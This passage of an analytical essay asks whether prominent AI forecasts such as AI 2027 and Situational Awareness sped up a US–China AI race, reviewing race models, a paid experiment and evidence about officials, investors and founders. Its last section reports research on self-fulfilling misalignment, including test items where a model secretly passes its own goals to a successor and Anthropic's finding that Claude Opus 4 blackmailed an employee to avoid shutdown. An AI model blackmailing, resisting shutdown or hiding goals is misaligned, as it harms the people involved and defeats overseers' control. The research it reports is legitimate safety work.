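Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their model with the Cold War. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were turning out missiles like sausages, hoping the United States would see that it was beaten. The US Air Force already believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and nobody could check, so the Americans hurried to build long-range missiles. By 1961 they had 40 and learned that the Soviet Union had four. Credible openness about Soviet missile numbers might have prevented the build-up. But the launch of Sputnik in October 1957, an open and genuine demonstration by a close rival, sped up the race to launch satellites.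 President Eisenhower had given the American satellite programme a low priority, but after Sputnik he rushed it, and the United States launched a satellite about four months later.

These cases illustrate the model but hardly test it, since the authors chose them to fit. Khrushchev's boast was false, so it is as much an example of bluffing as of secrecy. A distant laggard also doesn't always give up. In a related model from *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a moderately hostile laggard holds back from using a risky technology until it catches up. But according to Emery-Xu and colleagues' summary of that work, a wider gap makes a race between bitter enemies more dangerous. News that China was far behind might therefore reassure Washington without making Beijing any more careful.

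Racers can also use information to reach agreements, a possibility the two main models leave out. Armstrong and colleagues concede that secrecy can hinder trust. *The IAEA Solution* describes a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Both sides would need some idea of the gap between them to judge whether the pact was worth keeping, so hiding every measurement would make such pacts harder to maintain.

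### How a forecast could change the race

In Emery-Xu's model, everyone knows *m*, which measures how decisive the race is, and nobody can change it. In reality people have to guess, and a forecast can affect their guess. The authors suggest that states probably think a race is decisive if they expect fast progress or feel certain about the main technical facts. *AI 2027* encourages both beliefs. In its scenario, AI research speeds up fiftyfold within two years, and a two-month gap between OpenBrain and DeepCent matters enormously.

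In this model, a forecast that raises people's estimate of *m* usually makes the race more dangerous, even if it reveals nothing about a rival. It could also change the effect of news about rivals. Suppose American officials hear that a Chinese model is nearly as good as the best American one. Knowing this makes the race safer than guessing would if they think *m* is 3, but more dangerous if a forecast has convinced them that *m* is 10. Measurements like METR's might therefore be fairly harmless when people think *m* is low and harmful when they think it is high.

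The development of the atomic bomb is the closest historical parallel in the paper. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed enough for the US government to predict fairly well when it would have a bomb. It spent heavily, and it later went ahead with the first test although the physicist Edward Teller had worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, which the team's calculations had shown was improbable. The government had learned more about the technology but not about Germany's progress. However, the United States had also entered the war by then, which could explain much of the spending and secrecy on its own.

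Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that unfounded hype about rapid, certain progress can add to the danger. Their example was the excitement about language models in 2023, which they contrasted with a survey of experts who thought human-level AI was decades away. That example looks less convincing now. But an accurate forecast of fast, predictable progress is no safer, because it gives the people it convinces the same reason to skimp on safety, and a better-founded one.

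The states in these models already know exactly how likely a disaster is, so a warning can't correct their estimates. The models therefore leave out most of the good that a forecast is meant to do. One extension of Emery-Xu's model, in which states differ in how much they mind a disaster, comes closer to capturing it. The more they mind, the safer the race is, whatever they know about each other. A forecast should therefore also make the race safer if it persuades governments that losing control of AI would be catastrophic even for the winner.

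Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that anyone who accepts the usual case for racing should reach this conclusion anyway. That case assumes that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that states care above all about survival. On those assumptions, a state that is about to lose has a strong reason to start a war, and a system powerful enough to defeat a rival is powerful enough to be disastrous if its makers lose control of it. They add that the race would undermine liberal democracy. This is a good reply to someone who has thought through the whole forecast, but it helps less with the reader Karnofsky worried about, who takes in only the claim about power.

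### An experiment with paid players

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) studied what people actually do in a race, whereas a Nash equilibrium describes what calculating players would do. They recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and analysed the choices of 338 of them. The average age was 28.5, and 44% were South African. Each received £2 plus a bonus of up to £5.

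The participants played in pairs, each as a company developing a technology. In every round, each player chose Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them a step and a half and paid slightly more. From the fifth round on, the game had a 20% chance of ending after each round. The player ahead at the end won a prize worth £2, but a winner who had played Unsafe might suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the game. The chance of a setback rose in proportion to the share of rounds in which the winner had played Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

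Before collecting data, the researchers predicted that players would be more careful when the maximum was 90% than when it was 60%. They also predicted that players' general appetite for risk, measured with a choice between six gambles, would affect how often they chose Unsafe. The results supported neither prediction. From the second round on, players in both groups chose Unsafe about 56% of the time. Players in the 10% group, which the researchers added later, chose it 64% of the time, a small but statistically significant difference.

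They then explored the data for other patterns. The clearest was that players' odds of choosing Unsafe roughly doubled if their opponent had just chosen it. The evidence for the paper's title is weaker. The link between being behind and choosing Unsafe more often was statistically significant (p = 0.048) in only one version of the main analysis, and that result applies to rounds after both players had chosen Safe. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimates suggest that being behind went with slightly less Unsafe play. In the preregistered statistical model, which allows for differences between pairs, the effects of the opponent's move and of position both narrowly missed significance.

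The rules also gave players good reason to take risks. In Emery-Xu's terms, the game was as decisive as a race can be, because a lead of half a step won the whole prize. In a nine-round game with a maximum risk of 90%, a player who always plays Safe against an opponent who does the same gets half the prize. Playing Unsafe once would raise that to the whole prize, with a 10% risk of losing everything. People could be expected to take that bet often.

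A paid game can show that real people feel pressure to match a reckless rival, even when they bear the risk themselves, but not how strongly that pressure affects a company or a state. Someone playing for a few pounds doesn't have to answer to a board or a regulator. A setback in the game also hurt only the winner, whereas an AI disaster could hurt everyone, including people outside the race.

The experiment also didn't test whether having more information makes people take more risks. Both players could always see each other's moves and positions, so there was no comparison group without that knowledge, and nobody received a forecast. A new version could hide the opponent's position from some pairs and give others a forecast of how fast the technology would advance. That would separate the effect of information about a rival from the effect of a forecast about the field, which nobody seems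 to have done.

### Is talk of a race dangerous in itself?

Some scholars think describing AI development as a race is a hazard even if the description is wrong. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) distinguished the risks of the race story from those of an actual race. They worried about corner-cutting on safety and governance and a higher risk of conflict, and looked for other ways to talk about AI that would encourage cooperation. They also accepted that the rhetoric reflected real changes, such as companies competing for a small pool of researchers and China announcing plans for global leadership.

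By 2025 Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh had reached a stronger view. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, quote his conclusion that the story of China racing the United States to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". He does think there is a race, but between American companies, as Ó hÉigeartaigh's *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* makes plain in its title. (Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.)

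Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, by one of his co-authors, sets out the evidence about China. The Chinese government's main AI plan is about spreading AI through the economy and doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. Its latest five-year plan mentions general AI only as something to explore. The government has made no concerted attempt to gather the country's computing power in one place, which a serious state project would need. The article grants that some people who talk of a race have legitimate concerns, but it calls the idea of a race for decisive advantage a dangerous fiction that could become self-fulfilling.

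That could happen in the way Merton described for war. Rendall and colleagues think China may feel compelled to race if the story becomes widely believed, even if it isn't racing now. Transformer reports that a Chinese participant at a 2025 conference in Shanghai said the new US action plan, which opens by declaring a race for global dominance, had made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety measures. One remark is weak evidence, but it shows a plausible way for rhetoric in one country to weaken advocates of caution in another.

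Race rhetoric resembles a field-wide forecast more than news about a rival, since it is about what kind of contest this is. In the terms of the formal models, it amounts to claiming that *m* and *e* are both high. Aschenbrenner's warning that "the free world's very survival will be at stake", which *Against racing to AGI* (2025) quotes as the essence of the case for racing, puts enmity close to 1. American cabinet members were still using similar language in June 2026, according to Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026). Legal scholars writing in Lawfare object that AI competition has no finish line and that knowledge leaks quickly from one developer to another. If they are right, being slightly behind harms a country much less than the rhetoric implies, so there is less reason to skimp on safety.

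The main reply is that the competition is real and that it would be foolish not to mention it. *AI and Global Security* (2026), a Hoover Institution working paper, describes two barely controlled races, one between a handful of companies and one between the superpowers. Researchers at CSET, a Georgetown University centre that studies technology and security, agree that China is ahead in putting AI to use across society, but say that it has by no means de-emphasised AGI. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at Brookings, takes a position in between. He told Congress that China was competing in everything from chips to applications, but that its policymakers' goal was not AGI (Chan, 2026).

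Both sides accept that the companies are racing, but they disagree about whether the Chinese state is. The evidence that it isn't comes largely from published plans and visible spending. Rendall and colleagues say only that China doesn't appear to be racing "at any rate in public". A secret programme might not show up in this evidence, though one that needed enormous data centres would be hard to hide.

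Another reply, from Aschenbrenner, is to win the race by a wide margin and use part of the lead to work on safety. The 2013 model partly supports this, because a leader that knows its rivals' capabilities takes more precautions when its lead is larger. But the model treats capabilities as fixed, whereas a country that tries to widen its lead may provoke the other to speed up. The model also assumes that the leader cares about avoiding a disaster and knows how to do it. Rendall and colleagues doubt that the Trump administration would use its lead this way, since it has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would be properly aligned.

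*Against racing to AGI* points out that *AI 2027* predicts a race between the United States and China but doesn't endorse one. That distinction may not reassure an official in Beijing very much, because the official cares about whether the Americans will race. A detailed American forecast that they will is some evidence of it, even if the forecasters would prefer that they didn't.

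## Did the best-known forecasts speed up the race?

*Situational Awareness*, *AI 2027* and METR's measurements all reached people with the power to act on them. It is much harder to show that these publications changed what any of those people did, because governments and companies had plenty of other reasons to hurry and make most of their important decisions in private. The available evidence is a handful of interviews, some people's accounts of their own motives, and the order of events.

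### Washington

JD Vance, the US vice president, is the most senior known reader of *AI 2027*. Ross Douthat, a *New York Times* columnist, interviewed Kokotajlo for a podcast, which the *Times* published as *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (2025). Days later Douthat interviewed Vance in Rome, as Catholic News Agency (2025) reported. When they discussed AI, Vance said, "I actually read the paper of the guy that you had on." He didn't name the paper, but he almost certainly meant *AI 2027*.

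Douthat then asked whether the US government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know. He wondered whether Americans would end up "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." if America paused and China didn't. He added that the American government was not equipped to give full moral leadership on AI, and that he hoped the Pope would.

Mowshowitz, in *AI #117*, was pleasantly surprised. He thought Vance was taking the situation seriously, and he read the answer as an opening bid, suggesting that Vance might accept a pause if it was needed and China joined in. That reading is generous, since Vance never offered to pause on any terms. SE Gyges, a blogger and critic of *AI 2027*, argued that if the scenario was meant to make the White House take a pause seriously, it had failed completely, because in his answer Vance treated a pause mainly as a way to lose to China.

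Vance had reason to worry about China without *AI 2027*. The United States had restricted exports of advanced chips to China since 2022, and in January 2025 President Trump signed an order that made "global AI dominance" official policy. Douthat's question also mentioned the arms race as something Vance had already described. The scenario is more likely to have influenced Vance's willingness to discuss a pause at all. Three months earlier, he had opened a speech in Paris by saying he was there to talk about "AI opportunity" and not AI safety, as a guest on the podcast Keen On America recalled. But in Rome, Douthat asked him directly about a pause, and he might have given the same answer without having read anything.

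Vance's other answers suggest that the scenario hadn't persuaded him of its main claim. He expected "a relatively slow pace of change" in the economy. He pointed out that there are more bank tellers now than before the cash machine, and predicted that AI would let truck drivers sleep more and earn higher wages. Slow Boring's *Politicians need to take AI progress seriously* complained that he sounded like a venture capitalist. Someone who expected superintelligence by December 2027 would be unlikely to give these answers. Vance already had the rivalry in mind when he came to the interview, but he seems not to have adopted the scenario's dates.

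*Situational Awareness* also had readers close to political power. Mowshowitz mentions Ivanka Trump, who held no office. In November 2024, five months after the essays came out, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to build artificial general intelligence. This is close to the national project Aschenbrenner had called for. The resemblance and the timing make some influence plausible, but the commission's job is to look for threats from China, and it could have chosen the Manhattan Project as a model on its own.

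The AI Futures Project also reaches officials in person, through a tabletop exercise. According to its *About Us* page, it has run the exercise more than 30 times, with participants including congressional staffers and researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The four-hour game begins with a scenario set in April 2027, in which an American company has just built a superhuman coder and China has stolen it. Most games end with superintelligence, some include an invasion of Taiwan, and a few have escalated to a world war. The exercise might make participants determined to prevent such a race, or it might give them practice at competing in one.

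### Beijing

There is no public record of an official in Beijing reading an American forecast, but there is some evidence about what ordinary Chinese readers saw. A search of news sites, forums, video platforms and blogs found nine Chinese-language items about *AI 2027*, mostly from 4 to 7 April 2025, the first few days after its release.

Many Chinese versions of AI 2027 left out the race with China. An article on two mainstream sites, Sina Finance and The Paper, reprinted the scenario's timeline with every reference to China removed. Somebody uploaded a long podcast interview with Kokotajlo and Alexander to the video site Bilibili, with Chinese subtitles, but cut it off before the parts on the race and on misalignment. A blogger who labelled the scenario as science fiction kept the theft of the model and even the references to Taiwan, and the post had 24 readers two weeks later. The two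 Bilibili videos had 105 and 844 views.

A much larger discussion took place on Zhihu, a question-and-answer site, where one thread drew 155,480 views and more than 36 replies. Many contributors objected to what they saw as the scenario's hostility to China. Some called it half science fiction and suspected that its real aim was to influence American policy. A few urged their own government to be tougher on the United States or to take Taiwan. We would expect these last replies from Merton's account of war, but a few anonymous comments are not evidence about policy.

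It isn't clear who made the cuts. The *AI 2027* website stayed accessible in China, which suggests that writers and editors were censoring themselves and that the authorities didn't care much. Readers of the mainstream article got the dates and the intelligence explosion without the claim that America and China were fighting over it. If talk of a race is the dangerous part, they received a safer version than Americans did. But the most important readers are analysts who work for the Chinese government, who can read English and don't leave comments, so view counts can't measure their readership.

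If *AI 2027* had provoked China into racing, China should have done something like what the scenario describes for mid-2026. In the scenario, the Chinese leader commits to an all-out AI push, begins to nationalise the country's AI research and builds a huge data centre at the Tianwan nuclear power plant. A collective led by DeepCent soon uses nearly half of China's AI computing power. In May 2026, however, Kyle Chan told Douthat that it was hard to call the situation a race because the two countries had such different goals for AI, according to the description of *China's Not the Problem. We Are* (2026). The evidence that Transformer gathered supports the same view. China could still be racing in secret or start later, but American chip controls and the success of the Chinese company DeepSeek in early 2025 would explain such a push at least as well as the forecast would.

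### Investors

A commenter called titotal stated the worry about investors most clearly, in the discussion below *Enough about AI timelines* (Elmore, 2025), an essay by Holly Elmore, who leads the protest group PauseAI US. Titotal argued that if investors are persuaded that powerful AI is close but not that it is dangerous, they will rush to put money into the race. Elmore agreed. She thought that many AI safety messages present a well-researched forecast and then leave the audience to work out what to do about it.

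Ben West replied that he had been the corresponding author of a paper Elmore might have had in mind. He said he had worried about exactly this before publishing it, but didn't feel that his fears had come true. West didn't name the paper, but it was very probably METR's March 2025 study of time horizons. He is one of its two joint first authors, although one version lists Kwa as the corresponding author. The study's projection could excite investors. Kwa and colleagues calculated that if their trend continued, AI systems would be able to complete month-long software tasks sometime between mid-2028 and mid-2031.

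West gave two reasons for his relief. First, in his experience, almost everyone who sincerely believes that AI will soon be able to take over the world is frightened by the idea. Investors who talk about short timelines usually mean that AI companies' revenue will grow a hundredfold in five years. Second, most venture capital firms are too small to invest in the leading labs, so those that come to believe in rapid progress tend to fund startups that build products on the labs' models. West accepted that this might speed up AI too, for instance because such startups pay the labs for every use of a model, but that effect is much weaker than that of billions of dollars spent directly on training.

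He also looked for a rise in the share price of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, and didn't notice one. But this check could have caught only a very large effect. Nvidia was then worth nearly $3 trillion, so even a 1% rise, which would look like an ordinary day's movement, would have added almost $30 billion to its value.

West pointed out that the people who contact him are not a random sample of his readers, which is the main weakness of his testimony. Someone who saw METR's chart and bought shares had no reason to write to him. He thought that very large investors such as Masayoshi Son, the head of SoftBank, probably believe they have better information than he could publish, in which case publishing does little harm. He was also writing only a few weeks after the paper came out, before the chart had become well known. His account is therefore good evidence that the paper didn't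 cause an immediate rush, but weak evidence about slower effects.

Aschenbrenner's case is different because he became an investor himself. When he published *Situational Awareness*, he announced that he had founded an investment firm focused on AGI. His first backers included Patrick and John Collison, who founded the payments company Stripe, and the technology investors Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross. By the summer of 2025 the fund managed more than $1.5 billion, according to the *Wall Street Journal*. The essays surely helped him raise the money, since few people in their early twenties with no record of managing money could have raised that much without them.

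The fund may have done little to accelerate AI. It mostly trades the shares of listed companies, such as chipmakers and businesses that supply data centres with power. When it buys existing shares, the money goes to whoever sold them. The companies benefit indirectly if their share prices rise, because they can then raise money more cheaply. The fund's $1.5 billion was also small compared with other AI investment. In January 2025 OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to spend up to $500 billion on data centres over four years, and the fund's total is 0.3% of that. Its backers were committed to AI before they met Aschenbrenner, and without the fund they would probably have put much of the money into AI some other way.

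Aschenbrenner's fund weakens one defence of *Situational Awareness*, that people who believe its argument will become more cautious. He believed it and thought superintelligence could be disastrous, but he still set out to profit from its arrival. He could reply that wealth will give people who understand the risks more influence when it matters, and that if his fund didn't own those shares, someone else would.

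### Founders

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has warned for two decades that AI could kill everyone. But in February 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". Altman credited him with getting many people interested in AGI, helping the AI company DeepMind find funding and playing a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI.

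Altman may have been half teasing a critic, but part of his claim is easy to check. Two of DeepMind's founders, Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, met their early investor Peter Thiel in 2010 through a conference that Yudkowsky's institute organised. Thiel's money mattered because hardly anyone would then fund a company that aimed to build AGI. The conference helped them find funding, but Legg already wanted to build AGI and had written his doctoral thesis on machine superintelligence.

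The evidence about OpenAI is better, because Elon Musk later sued the company and his lawyers put old emails into the court record. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that he had thought about whether humanity could be stopped from developing AI and had concluded that it almost certainly couldn't. In that case, he wrote, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". This is close to the reaction Karnofsky feared. Altman had recently recommended Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* on his blog, so he was reading the warnings.

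OpenAI is therefore the strongest case of a warning contributing to the race. But it is evidence about warnings in general, not detailed forecasts, since neither Yudkowsky's essays nor Bostrom's book set out dates and milestones as *AI 2027* does. They also appeared when AGI was an obscure idea and attention to it could make more difference. Without them, Google would still have owned DeepMind, deep learning would still have worked, and competitors would surely have emerged at some point. But other companies rushed to catch up after OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022, so delaying OpenAI's founding by even a year or two might have mattered.

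Mechanize looks at first like a more direct example. Three former staff of Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, founded the company in April 2025, two weeks after *AI 2027* came out. Its stated aim is to automate all work in the economy, and it began by building simulated workplaces in which AI agents can train. Patrick Collison, Friedman and Gross, who had backed Aschenbrenner's fund, also invested in Mechanize.

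But short timelines can't have inspired the company, because its founders didn't have them. In a podcast quoted in a comment on Elmore's essay, co-founder Ege Erdil put the median time until rapid economic growth at about 35 years, and guessed that Matthew Barnett, another co-founder, would say 15 or 20. They had spent years studying what limits AI progress, decided that AI needed better training environments and set out to sell them. The harm, if there was any, came from doing forecasting research rather than from publishing it. Forecasters learn which bottlenecks matter most, and this is useful to anyone who wants to remove them. Cutting sensitive passages from Epoch's papers would not have stopped its staff from leaving to start a company. Other companies were already selling similar training environments to the labs, so the labs would have had suppliers anyway.

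### The charge that *AI 2027* is a sales pitch

Gyges makes a broader complaint than the one about Vance, arguing that many of the scenario's shakiest assumptions would be worth at least a hundred billion dollars to OpenAI if they were true. In the story, winning depends on computing power, and companies get ahead by using AI to automate AI research. Even in the happier ending, the president shuts down the AGI projects of the five trailing American companies and has most of their computing power sold to OpenBrain. Gyges claims that years at OpenAI taught Kokotajlo to see AI as a race in which he was on OpenAI's side, and that he wrote from this view, but doesn't accuse him of dishonesty.

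Gyges also thinks that American readers take *AI 2027* as a warning about China. Chinese AI is misaligned in both endings, and the only AI that turns out well is American. A reader could easily conclude that safety and an American victory are the same thing. Gyges adds that the thriller plot about Chinese theft distracts from the part about alignment.

*AI 2027* anticipates some of this in footnote 4, which notes that people sometimes mix prediction with recommendation in the hope of making the prediction come true. The authors write, "We emphatically are not doing this," and add that they hope the events they describe won't happen. They also explain that they invented OpenBrain to avoid singling out a real company. Kokotajlo left OpenAI over safety concerns, which would be odd if he wanted to promote the company.

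The footnote settles what the authors intended, and nothing else. Whoever started the rumour about Merton's bank may have wanted to save people's deposits. A better reply to Gyges is that in the race ending, the American company wins and everyone dies. An investor who reads to the end has learned that the product kills its customers. Some readers did take this in. In a question-and-answer session on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander's blog, one reader reported that most people they knew who took the scenario seriously had reacted with "hopeless, inert despair". That is a bad result for a warning, but it would be a worse one for a sales pitch. (A member of the team replied that they would publish a set of recommendations for governments and companies.)

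Gyges made one mistake that partly supports the complaint. *AI 2027* has OpenBrain improving its algorithms 50% faster with AI than it would without, and Gyges took this to mean 50% faster than its competitors. Gyges conceded the error when another reader pointed it out. But the misreading was easy to make, because the same sentence goes on to call beating competitors the more important point. If a hostile critic who was reading closely could mistake a measure of research productivity for a measure of who was ahead, a busy official could too.

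Gyges is largely right that the strategic claims in *AI 2027* resemble the ones AI companies make when they raise money, but the companies had been making them for years. In April 2023, two years before the scenario was published, TechCrunch published extracts from a document that Anthropic was showing to investors. It predicted that the companies with the best models in 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up. To show that the scenario itself worked as a pitch, Gyges would need to identify at least one investor who put money into a lab because of it, and no such investor is publicly known.

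### What the labs were already planning

AI companies made most of their plans to automate their own research before the best-known forecasts were published, so the forecasts can't have given them the idea for those plans.

| Date | AI companies | Forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | Anthropic's pitch to investors becomes public | |
| July 2023 | OpenAI announces plans for an automated alignment researcher | |
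| By May 2024 | Google runs its data centres with a scheduling method found by an AI agent | |
| June 2024 | | *Situational Awareness* |
| January 2025 | Altman says OpenAI is aiming for superintelligence | |
| March 2025 | | METR's first time-horizon paper |
| April 2025 | | *AI 2027* |
| October 2025 | Altman announces a goal of an automated AI researcher by March 2028 | |
| December 2025 | | AI Futures Project lengthens its timelines |

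The most telling entry is OpenAI's announcement in July 2023 that it would build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", as part of a plan to solve the main technical problems of aligning superintelligence within four years. That put the target in mid-2027, about when the later forecasts expected AI systems to take over AI research. The system was meant for safety research, but a system that can do one kind of AI research can probably do others. Aschenbrenner worked on the team that OpenAI set up to carry out the plan.

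The labs influenced the forecasts, even if the forecasts may also have influenced the labs. Kokotajlo's job at OpenAI included scenario planning, and *AI 2027* lists experience at the company among its sources. It opens with the fact that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years. When a forecast matches a company's plan, the forecaster may have been describing a plan the company already had.

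Google must also have begun work on AlphaEvolve, an AI agent that writes and improves algorithms, before either forecast came out. Google DeepMind announced the agent in May 2025. By then, Google had been using one of AlphaEvolve's discoveries for over a year to schedule work in its data centres, and the agent had sped up part of the training of Google's Gemini models.

Only Altman's goal, announced in October 2025, came after both forecasts. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* quotes him calling an automated AI researcher by March 2028 an "internal goal" and adding, "We may totally fail at this goal." *AI 2027* had forecast a superhuman AI researcher for August 2027, seven months before Altman's date. The attention paid to such forecasts may have made Altman more willing to announce a date, or made investors and recruits keener to hear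 one. But OpenAI had already been pursuing something similar for more than two years, and a rival unaware of Kokotajlo's forecasts could have chosen the same goal after seeing how quickly AI was learning to write code.

By October 2026, no one needed a forecast to get the idea of self-improving AI. *A New Report Sheds Light on the Secretive Race* (Perrigo, 2026) describes companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic as warning about it while working to build it.

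A table of dates can show that the labs had the idea first, but not how much of their money and staff they would have devoted to it if nobody outside them had been talking about an intelligence explosion.

### Separating cause from coincidence

Internal documents would be the most useful evidence. Altman's email to Musk is stronger evidence than any number of resemblances between forecasts and plans, because it records his reasoning while he was making the decision. It became public only through a lawsuit. Board papers that cited *AI 2027* as a reason to move researchers onto automation, or a government memo that cited *Situational Awareness* as a reason to fund a national project, would be similarly strong evidence. A memo that cited the forecast only to support a decision already made would be much weaker.

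The AI Futures Project's revision of December 2025 also offers some evidence of whether companies follow forecasts. It moved the group's dates later, largely because the group used a new forecasting model and not because of any setback in AI. Revisions are usually less informative, because a new AI model can lead forecasters to shorten their timelines and companies to spend more at the same time. If companies had been following the group's forecasts, some of them should have acted with less urgency after the revision. But the Irish Examiner, reporting the revision, found that AI systems able to do AI research were "still firmly an aim" of the leading companies. This suggests that they weren't following the group's dates very closely, though it is only one observation, and companies may respond more to alarming forecasts than to reassuring ones.

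Researchers could also run an experiment in which some investors and officials read all of *AI 2027*, others read a version without China or without the dates, and a third group reads only METR's trend. They could ask each group how much money it would put into AI companies and whether it would support a pause. The answers would be stated intentions, not decisions, but they would show which elements push people towards racing and which towards caution. With less effort, the AI Futures Project could ask the staffers and lab researchers who play its tabletop exercise the same few questions before the game, after it and again six months later.

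## Can forecasts of misbehaving AI make AI systems misbehave?

A forecast can also affect AI systems even if it persuades no human reader, because developers now train them on text that includes *AI 2027* and much of the argument about it. Some researchers worry that a model trained on accounts of AI systems deceiving their developers will become more likely to deceive its own. They call this self-fulfilling misalignment.

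### How training text could shape a model

Developers train a chatbot in stages. During pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous body of text. It can then continue almost any text, including one that begins "You are an AI assistant", and its continuation of that text is affected by everything in its training data about AI assistants. If the AI systems in that data mostly scheme against people, the model becomes more likely to continue the text with scheming. During post-training, developers reward the model for helpful and harmless answers, and for succeeding at tasks such as coding.

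Models can also act on descriptions of themselves. Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* gives an example in which researchers trained a model on sentences such as "The Pangolin chatbot answers in German" and "Latent AI makes Pangolin". When they told the model that it was Latent's AI, it answered in German.

Alex Turner, a Google DeepMind researcher, applied this idea to warnings about AI in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* (2025). He argued that training a powerful model on a blog post about powerful models having bad goals makes it more likely to adopt such goals. He wanted AI companies to measure the effect and, if it was real, to act quickly. Turner later told the publication Transformer that the problem was still "pretty hypothetical", though he thought the mechanism was probably real. He had noticed that many kinds of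 misbehaviour in AI models closely match earlier descriptions online. Those descriptions may have caused the misbehaviour, but they may also have been correct predictions, or researchers may find only what they look for.

Some critics replied that a capable AI would work out deception for itself, whatever its developers removed from its training data. Turner answered that a model can know what deception is without being disposed to deceive, and that the disposition was what worried him. Bronson Schoen, a commenter, raised the harder problem that a model could apparently pick up self-preservation from stories about people. Turner had cited an analysis of which training texts contributed most to a model's statement that it preferred to stay switched on. The top text was a script about HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, but the second was a story about a dying man facing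 a snake.

In at least one case, published research has visibly affected a commercial model. Anthropic researchers had run experiments in which a model received fictional instructions to serve a chicken company, Jones Foods, and to dismiss concerns about animal welfare. About 150,000 transcripts of these experiments ended up in the pretraining data of Claude Opus 4, without the instructions that explained the fiction. An early version of the model sometimes behaved as if it really had orders from Jones Foods. In its report on the model, Anthropic blamed the number of transcripts and their distinctive format. The company also checked for broader effects on the model's behaviour and concluded that they were very unlikely.

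### An experiment with four models

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) reports the first controlled test of Turner's idea. It compares four language models whose training data differed only in its content about AI. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and trained on about 550 billion tokens.

The researchers trained the first model on ordinary web text. For the second, they filtered out most discussion of AI, along with fictional villains such as HAL 9000. The filter flagged about 9% of the main training data. For the third, they kept the ordinary text and added invented articles, stories and research papers in which AI systems misbehave. For the fourth, they added similar documents in which AI systems behave well when the stakes are high. The added documents made up about 1% of the training text.

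The researchers then gave the models 4,174 questions, each describing a situation and offering two actions, one of them misaligned. The misaligned action might help an AI system keep its goals, gain resources or avoid being shut down. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the questions based on texts about AI safety, including *AI 2027*. One question comes from the passage in which Agent-4 works out how to make its successor, Agent-5, loyal to Agent-4. In the question, the model is designing its own successor and must choose between giving it the developers' goals and secretly passing on its own.

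The added documents covered the situations in the first set of questions, with about 2,800 documents for each question. The researchers wrote none for the second set, which came from textbooks, so that set shows whether the effects spread to other situations. The models chose the misaligned action this often:

| Training text about AI | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
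| AI text filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of misbehaviour added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of good behaviour added | 9% | 6% |

The second row is the best evidence that ordinary talk about AI makes models behave worse. But the filter removed nearly everything about AI, so the result doesn't show how much of the effect came from forecasts rather than films or news reports.

Adding stories of misbehaviour had a much smaller effect, raising the rate by six percentage points on the first set and not at all on the second. A model that answered at random would choose the misaligned action half the time, so even 51% doesn't indicate an overall preference for misbehaving. Stories of good behaviour had a far bigger effect, and the improvement carried over to the second set. Many of these stories show an AI considering a harmful action and deciding against it, which may teach a model more than leaving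 the subject out.

All four models then went through the same post-training. When the researchers also instructed them to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary text chose the misaligned action 34% of the time on the first set, and the model trained on good examples did so 9% of the time. With or without the instruction, the model trained on extra stories of misbehaviour did better than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train away. But timing seems to matter, because some models that saw such stories only late in pretraining stayed worse after post-training.

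The researchers could afford to train each version only once, so small differences between models may be due to chance. Choosing between two written answers is also very different from sabotaging a research project, which models of this size couldn't do. The post-training was simpler than a leading company's, and its safety examples dealt mostly with misuse by people, not with deception or power-seeking by AI. More thorough post-training might remove more of the difference.

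### Did science fiction teach Claude to blackmail people?

Anthropic thinks self-fulfilling misalignment has already happened in its own models. In one test, an AI system reading a fictional company's email learns that the company is about to shut it down and that the employee responsible is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the employee up to 96% of the time, according to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*.

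Anthropic considered two main explanations. Its post-training might have accidentally rewarded such behaviour, or the model might have picked it up in pretraining and post-training had failed to discourage it. Anthropic now believes the second explanation is largely right. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of conversations, whereas in the blackmail test the model has to act on its own with tools such as email.

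In *Teaching Claude Why*, the fuller technical account, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) suggest that Claude treated the test as the opening of a dramatic story and fell back on what it had learned about AI characters in pretraining, "most likely" from science fiction. One piece of evidence is that the model misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario wasn't called Claude, as if its safety training applied mainly to a character of that name.

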